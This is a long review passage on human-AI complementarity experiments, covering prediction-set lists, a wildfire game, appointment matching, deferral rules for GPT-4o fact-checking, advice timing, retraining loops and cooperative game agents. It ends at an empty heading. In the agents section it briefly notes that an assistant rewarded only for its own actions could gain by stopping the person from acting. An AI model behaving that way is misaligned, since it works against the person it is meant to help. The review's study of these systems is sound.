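The researchers collected live answers for all 19,200 pairings of a photograph with a possible list, then calculated the accuracy that each α would have produced. This calculation assumes that a person's answer depends only on the photograph and list in front of her, not on the lists she saw earlier. The assumption is much weaker than the one behind ordinary offline evaluation, because these people did choose from the lists. But the calculation leaves out anything people might learn from long use of one setting, such as how often its lists lack the right answer.

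### Whether people should be able to leave the list

Under the strict version, a person who can plainly see a bear must give a wrong answer if "bear" isn't on the list. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore also tested a lenient version, which encouraged participants to choose from the list but let them pick any category through an "Other" option. Participants were less accurate with the lenient version at every competitive value of α.

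For example, suppose 95 of 100 lists contain the right answer. Letting people choose an answer outside the list can help only on the other five. If they get three of those right, they cancel the gain by wrongly leaving the list in three of the 95 cases where they would otherwise have been right, an error rate of just over 3%. People who are right only 76% of the time by themselves could easily make that many mistakes.

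The researchers' own explanation is less convincing. They point out that, in the lenient version, people found the right answer when it wasn't on the list less often than they got it wrong when it was. But some of those wrong answers were on the list, so people could have chosen them in the strict version too. Only the cases where people chose a wrong answer outside a list that contained the right one count against leniency. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

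The experiment is conclusive only for people like its participants, who were less accurate than the classifier and had no information beyond the photograph. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient may know why the right diagnosis is missing from the list. For her, the five lists in a hundred that omit the right answer could matter more than the occasional mistake of choosing outside a good list. Participants in the lenient version may also have had little chance to learn how reliable the lists were, so practice might have helped them.

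*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024), from the same group, addresses the objection. It defines *counterfactual harm* as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system. Under the assumption about shorter lists, this happens exactly when the list leaves out the right answer and the person would have chosen it alone. Developers can therefore estimate the harm before anyone uses the system, from answers that people gave without it.

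If people are right 76% of the time without the system, 5% of lists lack the right answer, and the two are unrelated, the lists turn a right answer into a wrong one in 0.76 × 5% = 3.8% of cases. (In practice the two are probably related, since hard images are hard for both people and the system.) A system that raised accuracy from 76% to 90% would then have corrected 17.8% of cases and spoiled 3.8%, but average accuracy would show only the net gain of 14 percentage points.

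The estimate depends on the version of the assumption that nobody can check. If shorter lists help only on average, the harm could be as high as the first figure plus the share of cases in which the person would have been wrong alone and the list contains the right answer. In the example, that share is 0.24 × 95% = 22.8%, so the harm could be anywhere from 3.8% to 26.6%.

The paper gives a method for choosing cut-offs that keep the estimated harm below a limit set by the developer. On recorded answers from two human studies, reducing harm also lowered accuracy. A hospital might accept lower accuracy if it considers an error caused by the system worse than one the doctor would have made anyway. Such a hospital could still object to the strict version, even though its average accuracy is higher.

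### Lists that leave out a tempting wrong answer

A cut-off admits labels in order of their scores, so any list that isn't empty includes the label the classifier scored highest. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, show that including this label can be a mistake. In their example, A has a 40% chance of being the right answer, B 35% and C 25%. The person never confuses B with C. But when the answer is B or C and A is available, she picks A 40% of the time, and when the answer is A, she guesses.

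| List | How often she is right |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

The best list leaves out A, the most likely answer. The person choosing from it then fails whenever the answer is A, but always succeeds when it is B or C, because the list contains no option she would wrongly choose instead.

Finding the best list is computationally intractable in general, so De Toni and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. For each k, it takes the k highest-scoring labels and builds a list from them one at a time, always adding the label that most improves the person's predicted accuracy. It keeps the best list it finds across all steps and values of k. The accuracy that the behaviour model predicts for this list is never lower than for a list made with a cut-off.

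De Toni and colleagues tested these improved lists only on simulated people, who followed exactly the behaviour model that the algorithm assumes. On photographs with the same distortion as in the live study, accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 91.9% for the best ordinary lists. The gain was 1.4 points on the most distorted photographs and zero on the least distorted.

Compared with the live answers, the behaviour model followed the rise and fall of real people's accuracy as α changed, but tended to overestimate it. Real people with the best ordinary lists therefore probably scored below 92%, or at most about 7 points above the classifier. Better lists could raise live accuracy by half a point, but errors in the behaviour model could easily cancel that gain.

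### The wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from the photograph study, where each answer was independent, to a game in which each move affects the next. The player sees a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire, and at each step chooses one burning tile to put out. Meanwhile, each burning neighbour ignites a healthy tile with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on how many trees the healthy tile has. A tile with a probability of 30% and two burning neighbours catches fire 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is out.

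The AI is a standard model, trained on 150,000 games to play alone. It gives each burning tile a value, rescaled so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The player may choose any tile whose value is within ε of the best. If four tiles have values of 1.00, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40, the player can choose from two of them when ε is 0.10 and from three when it is 0.20. Setting ε to 1 allows any burning tile, while setting it to 0 allows only the best tile or tiles.

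The system also adds a small random boost, typically about 0.01, to every value except the best. This makes similar values of ε produce similar average results, when otherwise a tiny change in ε could admit a tile and change how the game goes. A search can therefore rule out a whole range after testing one point in it. The search algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and has people play some games at the midpoint of each half. It drops any interval whose average result trails the best by more than a set margin, splits the remaining intervals in half, and repeats with more games and a smaller margin.

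In the live study, 1,600 people from Prolific each played ten games. The researchers tested 40 values of ε, with 400 games at each, then ran the search on the recorded results. The search found the best value, but the run they describe allowed 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played, so it had to reuse some. A developer without such records might need a great many players.

People did best with ε at about 0.1, when they averaged 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. Across all games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, the team's results differed significantly from both (p = 0.01). Several other values of ε also gave complementarity, so the result doesn't depend on a single setting. But the researchers seem to have picked the range because it did best in these same games, which would make the 2.31% somewhat too high.

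Simulations had roughly predicted the best value of ε. Before the study, the researchers asked 30 volunteers to play 200 games without help. For each starting position, they then chose the simple strategy whose scores were closest to the volunteers' scores. Simulated players using these strategies did best with ε between 0 and 0.3. This is one of the few cases where researchers tuned a system on simulated people first and real people then did best within the predicted range, although the range was wide.

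### How much the player adds

The reward in the game is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so the percentages are reductions in tiles lost. If unaided people lose 50 tiles, a 29.65% improvement means that the team loses 35.2. That is 2.31% better than the AI alone, which loses 36.0. Replacing the player with the AI would save 14.0 tiles, and having the player choose among the actions the AI rates highest would save another 0.8. The AI alone accounts for about 94% of the team's improvement over unaided people.

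Even the 0.8-tile gain may not measure her skill. At ε = 0.1 she chooses among tiles that the AI rates almost equally, so the system prevents most of her mistakes. The study lacked a useful control, which would be a computer that picks at random from the same tiles. If that computer did worse than the AI, her judgement would be worth more than 0.8 tiles, because she would also be making up that loss. If it did better, the AI's ranking of its top choices must be poor, and some of the gain would come from picking at random.

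Straitouri and colleagues note that their method ensures that the team performs at least as well, on average, as either member alone. This is because the search can always choose an ε near 0, which leaves the AI in charge, or an ε of 1, which leaves the person in charge. The guarantee is useful, but a system in which the person contributes nothing would also satisfy it. For a real fire service, 2% fewer losses might easily justify a person's time. When less is at stake, it might not, and a better-trained AI could eliminate the team's advantage.

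The game also had no lenient version, so it can't show whether players would have done better if they could override the AI when they saw a clear danger.

### Matching patients to appointments

In the third experiment, the system made some decisions, which people couldn't undo, and left the rest to them. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, asked 800 people to assign patients to appointments at an imaginary hospital so that as many as possible would attend. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with two places each. The system, called CoMatch, first made the matches it was most confident in and removed those patients from view. The participant then had two minutes to match the remaining patients, whose number, b, ranged from 5 to 20. Each person completed eight tasks with different values of b, for a total of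 6,400 tasks.

This resembles deferral, but the decisions depend on one another, since a patient assigned to the Monday slot takes a place that someone else might need. CoMatch therefore chooses all its matches together to maximise their total predicted attendance.

The researchers gave participants better information than they gave the algorithm. Participants saw each patient's true chance of attending each slot, shown as a shade of green, while the algorithm had only the average for that type of patient. For some combinations of patient type and slot, the average was 40%, but most individual patients were either very likely or very unlikely to come. This setup imitates a receptionist who knows things about patients that the hospital's records don't show.

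Results improved as participants were given more of the patients to match. They were best at b = 18, where the algorithm makes only two of the 20 matches, and fell slightly beyond that. The team with b = 18 showed complementarity.

Those two matches seem to help mainly by saving time. As b rose, participants more often ran out of time, and the researchers then assigned the leftover patients at random. Participants who finished every task performed close to the best possible level even with all 20 patients. With a limit of three or four minutes, the best value of b might well have been 20, meaning the algorithm would match no patients.

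The best number of matches for the algorithm to make also depended on the participant's skill. The best 40% of participants did best with no algorithm, and the middle 20% did best when it made five matches. For the weakest 40%, the best number was 18 if the researchers scored unfinished tasks by assigning leftover patients at random, and 10 if they left those patients without an appointment. A hospital that had the algorithm make 18 matches for every staff member would slightly reduce the performance of its best staff.

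As in the other two experiments, each participant worked with many settings, one after another, and the researchers later found the best one by replaying the stored results. The data are live because people responded to the reduced task, but nobody worked for long with the system at b = 18.

Participants' advantage came entirely from the shades of green, which are just numbers. An algorithm given those numbers could have found the best possible matching in every task without human help. The experiment therefore shows that people can use better information when they have it, and that removing a few patients helps them when time is short. How much a real receptionist would add depends on how much she knows that the hospital could not record.

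## Rules for when to automate and when to advise, fitted to measured behaviour

The wildfire and appointment studies found the best setting by having people work at every setting. More complicated rules have too many possible versions to try them all. Researchers can instead measure how people respond to an AI, calculate the best rule from those measurements, and test it on new people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) did this most fully in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, forecasting how well each rule would work before anyone used it. Their August 2026 version adds a forecast for a newer AI model.

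### One curve instead of a theory of behaviour

Their method suits questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives each statement a probability x of being true. These probabilities are calibrated, so an AI that decides alone and picks the more likely answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

Let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. Developers can then choose a rule in four steps:

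1. Show people x for many statements and record how often they are right at each value. This gives V(x).
2. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy at the same x. Let the AI decide wherever it does better, and defer the other statements to people.
3. Decide how much to tell people about the deferred statements. Suppose half have x = 0.4 and half have x = 0.6. People who see the exact figures will score the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6), while people who know only that the statements are 50% likely to be true will score V(0.5). If the V curve bends upwards (is convex), the exact figures are at least as good.
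4. Forecast team accuracy by averaging over all the statements, using V(x) for the deferred ones and the AI's accuracy for the rest.

A person may get a statement wrong because she distrusts the AI, overrates her own hunch or doesn't bother to look anything up. V(x) includes all these errors, so developers can choose a rule without separating them. But they must assume that accuracy depends only on the probability people learn, not on the wording or how the system picks cases. For example, people told "70% likely" must be as accurate as people told "either 50% or 90% likely, with equal chances".

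### Fact-checking with 3,501 people

Agarwal and colleagues preregistered their design. They used about 42,000 statements based on Wikipedia, 65% of them true, and took probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and saw the right answer after each statement.

In July 2024, 1,501 people checked 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but the two did well on different statements:

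| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | People who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

When the AI gave a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true, people would have done better by copying its answer. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those it rated 50%, but the reduced effort made their own judgement only slightly worse.

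The main problem was overconfidence. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the excess weight participants gave their own judgement would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1. In earlier research, by contrast, radiologists gave AI too little weight and did not overrate their own judgement. A rule fitted to crowdworkers' behaviour may therefore be wrong for experts.

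The measured curve was close to convex, so the best rule was for the AI to decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and for people to decide the other cases with the exact probability shown to them. GPT-4o itself is a standard model, but the system as a whole is team-trained, as with prediction sets.

In September 2024, 2,000 new people checked 40 statements each, eight under each of five rules.

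| Rule | Forecast accuracy | Live accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
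| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

(The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided. The forecast for the third rule is simply the July result.)

Every forecast was within 1.6 points of the live result, and the rule with the best forecast also did best live. But the forecasts for the first two rules were easier to get right. Under the first rule, the AI decides about 55% of the statements, and both the forecast and the "live" figure use its calibrated accuracy for those, so an error in predicting how well people would do counts for less than half as much.

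The differences between rules were harder to forecast. When people made every decision, showing them the AI's probability was forecast to add 6.2 points but added only about 3.5. One reason is that the forecast for people working without the AI came from statements the AI had rated about 65% likely to be true. These were harder than average, because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people, so the forecast was too low. The other reason is that people who saw the exact probability did 1.2 points worse in September than in July, perhaps because the session was longer and they switched between rules.

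Even so, the curve predicted people's accuracy better than stored answers from people working alone did. Under the rule with three rounded probabilities, people were right on 73% of the statements in the "probably false" group and 78% in the "probably true" group, close to the curve's forecasts of 73% and 79%. An ordinary offline evaluation would have predicted 61% and 74%, the scores of people without the AI on the same groups.

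Offline evaluation can also underestimate how well deferral without advice works. Suppose the AI decides every statement it rates as more than 58% likely to be true, and people judge the rest without seeing its probability. People's accuracy on the deferred statements is 61.2% when estimated from stored answers. The estimate from the curve is 65.3%, because it accounts for people answering "false" more often when they know that fewer of their statements are true. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this rule live.

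### What people added to the AI

The best rule scored 1.6 points higher than GPT-4o alone (p < 0.001). At an average of 20 seconds per statement, each additional correct answer required about 21 minutes of human work. Hiding the AI's probability on the deferred statements lowered accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing who decided each statement rather than from advice.

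Agarwal and colleagues used their data to examine exaggerated confidence, which Vodrahalli and colleagues had found helpful in short sessions. If people made every decision and treated the exaggerated probabilities as honest, accuracy would be 74.7%. Once people learned what the exaggerated figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% forecast for honest figures. Both results are calculated rather than observed, but they support the worry that the benefit would wear off.

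To forecast results with a newer AI, the researchers kept the July 2024 curve but replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, Sol alone judged 86.4% of statements correctly. The best rule would defer 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people decided every statement while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

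Even the 0.4 points are uncertain. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. The forecast also assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol exactly as they did to one from GPT-4o, which nobody has yet tested with participants.

### Advising only when the person is likely to be wrong

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), participants first estimated the chance that a US defendant released before trial would commit another crime or miss a court date. A program then decided whether to show them advice from a risk algorithm trained on past cases.

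The researchers trained the program on 6,250 predictions by 250 people who had seen no advice. It learned to predict when the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth than the person's, but not whether the person would accept the advice.

In the live experiment, 1,096 crowdworkers each judged 50 defendants. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all predictions. A false alarm means a defendant followed the release terms but received a risk estimate above 30%. A missed violation means a defendant broke the terms but received an estimate of 30% or less.

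| When people saw advice | Share of predictions with advice | Score | False-alarm rate | Missed-violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random | 25% | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| When the learned rule chose | 37% | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Always | 100% | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| Only when the algorithm really was closer | 39% | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The learned rule beat constant advice by 0.011, although the margin of error is about 0.009. The last row shows how much better a perfect rule could do, but it would need to know the outcome in advance. The algorithm alone scored 0.80, so the team with the learned rule did not show complementarity on this measure. The team did slightly better than the algorithm when Noti and Chen scored plain error instead of squared error.

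The researchers used the offline data to set how often the rule should advise, not to forecast the team's score. In the stored predictions, the algorithm was closer to the truth than the person 33% of the time, so they set the rule to give advice equally often. In the live test, the rule gave advice on 37.0% of predictions, and the algorithm was closer than the person's first guess on 37.5%. Among new participants who never saw advice, the algorithm was closer 48% of the time. Participants who worked with the learned rule therefore made better first guesses relative to the algorithm and needed advice less often.

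People also followed advice more closely when it was rare. They moved about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the algorithm's when advice was constant, and about four-fifths of the way under the learned rule. The wording could explain part of this difference, because the learned rule's message warned people that their estimate was probably far off. But people who received advice at random, with a neutral message, moved almost as far, and those among them who happened to get less advice followed it more.

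The learned rule led to about 10 fewer false alarms per 100 defendants than constant advice, but 3 more missed violations. It is therefore the better choice only if a missed violation is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. The gap between errors about Black and white defendants was larger with the learned rule than with no advice, though about the same as with constant advice.

### Accuracy now or learning for later

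In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's skills as well as their decisions. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. For each question, a program picked one of four options: no support, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation and explanation shown only on request.

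The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen support. They then used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation, to find the best support. The reward for each choice was

(1 − λ) · p + λ · d

where p is 1 if the person's current answer is right, and d is 1 if she later answers a test question on the same topic correctly without help. Setting λ = 0 gives a policy for immediate accuracy, and λ = 1 gives one for learning.

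Two live experiments followed, with 316 and 964 people. In both, the accuracy policy led to better decisions than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking scored 75% with the accuracy policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI.

But the program knew whether the AI's recommendation was right, and mostly withheld the wrong ones. With only two plans to choose from, a system that knows the recommendation is wrong also knows the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a system to know this. A real system would have to estimate when the AI is wrong, and might not show complementarity.

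In both experiments, people did not learn significantly more with the learning policy than with the fixed kinds of support. The paper reports its hypothesis about learning as supported, but the hypothesis was only that the policy would do at least as well. In the first experiment, people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). The larger experiment did not replicate this result.

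The stored data had suggested that the two personality groups would learn best with different support, and this difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). But the data were sparse, because the method distinguished 64 situations with four kinds of support in each, and the 3,408 stored decisions averaged only about 13 per combination. For learning, it had at most 852 test answers. The kinds of support may also be part of the problem, since none of the four reliably helps people learn.

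### A separate rule for each person

Bhatt and colleagues built Modiste, a program that starts with no data about a new user and learns which kind of support suits her as she works. They treat this as a *contextual bandit* problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses an option, gets the result of that option only, and uses it to choose better next time. For each new case, Modiste estimates how often the user errs with each kind of support, based on similar earlier cases. It usually picks the kind with the lowest estimated error, but sometimes tries one it has little data on. It then records whether her answer was right.

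Thirty participants each classified 100 animal pictures alone, with a model's prediction, or with other people's answers. The researchers had blurred or otherwise corrupted the pictures so that each kind of support worked well only for certain animals. Another 50 people each answered 60 exam questions on four subjects, with or without an answer from a version of GPT-3.5.

| Task | Simulated people | Live participants |
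|---|---|---|
| Animal pictures | Error 19 points lower than with the best fixed support | Lower error than with every fixed support (p < 0.001) |
| Exam questions | Error 7 to 13 points lower than with GPT-3.5 always shown | No difference from GPT-3.5 always shown |

(The simulated figures are for the better of two versions of Modiste and leave out people for whom support made no difference.)

The gain persisted on the pictures, where the researchers had made sure that no single kind of support was best. On the exam questions, most live participants did better with GPT-3.5, so there was little to personalise. Modiste's results still varied less from person to person.

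These tests were very small, with five people per condition for the pictures and ten for the exam. Bhatt and colleagues scored only each person's last ten answers, so the comparison on pictures rests on 50 decisions per condition. This scoring also ignores mistakes people made earlier, while Modiste was still trying out unsuitable support. The method also needs the right answer immediately after every decision.

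### Retraining on decisions the model has influenced

Many organisations never learn what the correct decision was. They train a model on their employees' decisions, give the model to the employees, and later retrain it on the new decisions. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, examine how the quality of decisions changes as this loop repeats. Each new model imitates the decisions people made with the previous one, so it is better if they improved on that model's suggestions and worse if they made them worse. Quality stops changing when people's decisions are as good as the model's.

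To test whether people make a model's suggestions better or worse, the researchers used the knapsack problem, which has a known best answer. A person picks from 18 items, each with a weight and a value, to get the most value without exceeding a weight limit. In the study, 1,408 people completed ten problems each. The analysis includes 1,289 of them, 776 of whom saw suggestions from one of six models. The models' solutions averaged between 72% and 92% of the best possible value, depending on the model.

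People reached 90.9% without suggestions, 89.4% with the worst model and 92.6% with the best. The drop with the worst model could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Larger bonuses made no difference for people working without a model.

These results imply that performance would rise as each new model learned from the decisions people made with the previous one. A company that started with the 72% model would collect decisions that score 89.4%. A new model that imitated them perfectly would also score 89.4%, and people using it would do slightly better. Sühr and colleagues conclude that scores would level off at about 92%.

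However, nobody retrained a model during the experiment. Each participant worked with one fixed model, and the researchers inferred the path by joining the results for different models. They also assumed that each new model perfectly imitates the decisions it learns from, which is a strong assumption but may not matter much here. If people's results rise in a straight line from the worst model to the best, one extra point of model quality adds only about 0.16 points to those results. If every new model scored 3 points below the decisions it learned from, the loop would settle with a model at about 89% and people still at about 92%.

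The end point is less certain. With the best model, people improved on the suggestions by only 0.5 points, not a significant difference (p = 0.46). This is consistent with a stable point at 92%, but also with a slow rise beyond it, and the experiment didn't include a better model. The total benefit is small either way, because people started at 90.9% without help. They would have done better by always submitting the more valuable of their own solution and the model's, but they often didn't, even though the screen showed both values.

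Noti and Chen's experiment shows how retraining could lose information. People working without advice predicted zero risk for 10.5% of defendants, and these predictions were more accurate than their predictions on average. The algorithm never predicted zero. Among people who always saw its advice, the share of zero predictions was only about 2%, so an algorithm retrained on their predictions would have little chance to learn when zero is right. When the learned rule decided whether to show advice, the share was 11%.

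In the fact-checking forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, people who decided every statement with Sol's help would be right less often than Sol alone, so a model trained to imitate them would be worse than Sol. Under the best rule, people would decide only the statements on which they are more accurate than Sol. Retraining on only those decisions should help a little.

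## Agents and language models trained with simulated partners, then tested with people

The systems described so far make one or two choices per case, such as whether to show a person advice. An AI that holds a conversation, or cooks with someone in a video game, makes hundreds of choices, and each depends on what the person has just done. Because researchers can't measure how people respond to every possible sequence of choices, they build a *simulated partner*, a behaviour model that acts or speaks in the person's place, and train the AI through thousands of interactions with it.

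Most of this training uses *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The AI and its partner complete a whole game or conversation and get a single score. Training then makes the AI more likely to repeat choices that tended to lead to high scores and less likely to repeat those that led to low ones. Because the two share the score, the AI can raise it by helping its partner as well as by doing the work itself. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions could gain by stopping the person from acting.

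The weakness of training with a simulated partner is that it favours whatever works with that particular partner. Suppose a simulated cook always steps aside when blocked. The AI can then raise the score by never giving way, and this will look like good teamwork in a test with the same simulated cook. A human cook may expect the AI to move, leaving both stuck.

### Overcooked

In *self-play*, an AI trains with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the program. In a shared task, a mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an AI that chooses a route worth 8 points if its partner makes the best move. If the partner makes the other move, they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

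The researchers tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and serve it. For each of five kitchen layouts, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They split the recordings in half and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. One model served as a training partner and the other as a test partner.

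The team-trained agent (a program that takes a series of actions) is the one that trained with the first model. Self-play agents are the closest here to a standard model, because their training uses no information about people. They scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the simulated test partner they struggled to match an agent that only copied human moves. The team-trained agent did much better with the same partner.

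In the live study, 60 crowdworkers each played all five layouts with one agent, which was team-trained, trained in self-play, or trained with a changing population of other agents. Teams with the team-trained agent scored highest on three layouts and about as well as the best alternative on the other two. Its overall lead was significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01), although the test seems to count each person's layouts as separate data points. The agents ranked in the same order as in simulation, but the team-trained agent's gain was smaller.

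Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gain shrank because real people adapt. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same path, even when someone was standing in the way. Real players could learn to keep clear, which the simulated partner never did. Offline evaluation therefore underestimated the self-play agent. Amin and colleagues worried that people would respond badly to a team-trained adviser, whereas in Overcooked people responded well to the self-play agent, the alternative to the team-trained one.

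The results also depended on how well the imitation model played. On two layouts it was a poor model of people, and the agent trained with it did less well. Carroll and colleagues also built an agent that calculated near-optimal moves from a model of its partner. This agent did well when it had the exact model of its test partner, but with the other imitation model it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. Both models imitated the same pool of players, so they probably resembled each other more than either resembled a real person.

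Carroll and colleagues doubt that training with an imitation model helps only by exposing the agent to more varied situations, since training with a population of agents also adds variety and didn't help. Other researchers have since tried to get enough variety from artificial partners alone. But if all those partners aim for the highest score, they don't represent people with other preferences. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wants to make tomato soup, but an agent trained with such partners ignores this and spoils the soup with onions.

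*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a test of four agents with 25 people. A convention is an unspoken agreement, such as both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen. One agent, CoMeDi, had trained for a varied set of conventions. On one layout, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and CoMeDi was the only agent with which they scored significantly higher. But the p-value was 0.045, which is weak evidence when researchers test four agents.

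The design of these studies also affects how much people can adapt. In *CooT* (2025), each participant played with seven agents on each of three layouts. This removes differences in skill between groups, but it also gives participants practice at adjusting to unfamiliar partners. In Carroll and colleagues' study, each participant played with only one agent.

### An agent that shows where it is going

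Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Behavior*, built a simulated partner that tries to work out what the agent intends, which the partners in Carroll and colleagues' study did not do. In their game, a person and an agent move around a grid of 64 squares. Each has their own star and triangle, and they earn points only if both reach the same shape without colliding. They can see each other's moves but can't communicate.

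The researchers first recorded 190 people and trained a network to predict their next move. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 45% for a model that assumes people always take the shortest path. They then modelled how a person guesses the agent's goal. She starts with some belief about each goal and updates it after every move:

belief in a goal ∝ starting belief × chance of each observed move if the agent has that goal

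where the chances are multiplied together. To calculate them, the model assumes that she expects the agent to move as a typical person would.

This gave three agents. The first trained in self-play, the second (the "behaviour agent") with a simulated person who ignores what the agent is doing, and the third (the "belief agent") with a simulated person who guesses the agent's goal. The table shows average rewards in simulation for the main game and for a simpler one in which the players move in separate grids and can't collide.

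| Game | Simulated person | Self-play agent | Behaviour agent | Belief agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared grid | Plays optimally | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Shared grid | Typical, ignores the agent | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Shared grid | Typical, guesses its goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Separate grids | Plays optimally | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Separate grids | Typical, ignores the agent | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
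| Separate grids | Typical, guesses its goal | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

In the live test of the main game, 200 new workers each played 30 rounds with one of the agents. The belief agent's teams scored highest, and the p-values suggest that the behaviour agent's teams came second and the self-play agent's last. The difference between the self-play and behaviour agents had p < 0.0001, and the difference between the behaviour and belief agents had p = 0.0014. If the groups were similar in size and spread, the first difference was larger. The self-play agent must then have scored below the behaviour agent, because scoring above it by the larger difference would have put it above the belief agent too.

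A later version of the paper describes a test with 400 workers and five agents, some of which had trained with varied artificial partners. The belief agent again performed best.

The simpler game is a better test than the main game of whether people guess the agent's goal as the model assumes. In the main game, the belief agent is first or second with every simulated person, so it may have won with real people simply because it is a safe choice. In the simpler game, if people had ignored its moves, it should have lost badly to the behaviour agent (0.46 against 0.76). With 300 real workers it won instead (p < 0.0001), so many of them were probably paying attention to its moves.

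The belief agent can help by making its goal obvious. In one layout, it began by moving up towards its star, and 10 of 12 people went to their own star. The self-play agent moved down, which revealed little about its goal, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the matching shape. Clear signals matter because people are poor at inferring goals from ordinary moves. Yu and colleagues showed people another player's path in the simpler grid and asked which of two goals the player was heading for. People were right 59% of the time, not far above chance.

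### Helping a builder whose plan is hidden

In AssistanceZero, the AI assistant has to guess the person's goal. A player builds a house in a small version of Minecraft, a block-building game, using a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The pair gains a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and loses a point for each incorrect placement or removal. There are more than 10^400 possible blueprints, so the assistant predicts the finished house and the player's next action from what she has done so far, then searches for moves that are likely to help.

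Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several simulated builders with the real ones. After ten minutes, the people had finished 80% of the house. Builders trained only to maximise the score finished at least 99%, and one that only imitated people finished 41%. The researchers chose a mixture that imitates people but also plans ahead, which finished 75%.

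With this simulated builder, the assistant cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or remove by 27%, from 245 to 179. Another assistant, trained to imitate a human helper, cut it only to 241.

The live study had 16 participants, who each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7, and the human expert at 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test).

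The two assistants ranked in the same order as in simulation, but the imitating assistant was easy to beat. It had learned from only about nine recorded sessions of human help and did almost nothing even in simulation. The live study also did not compare assistants trained with different simulated builders, so it can't show whether making the simulated builder more realistic helped real people.

### Answers that a listener should believe

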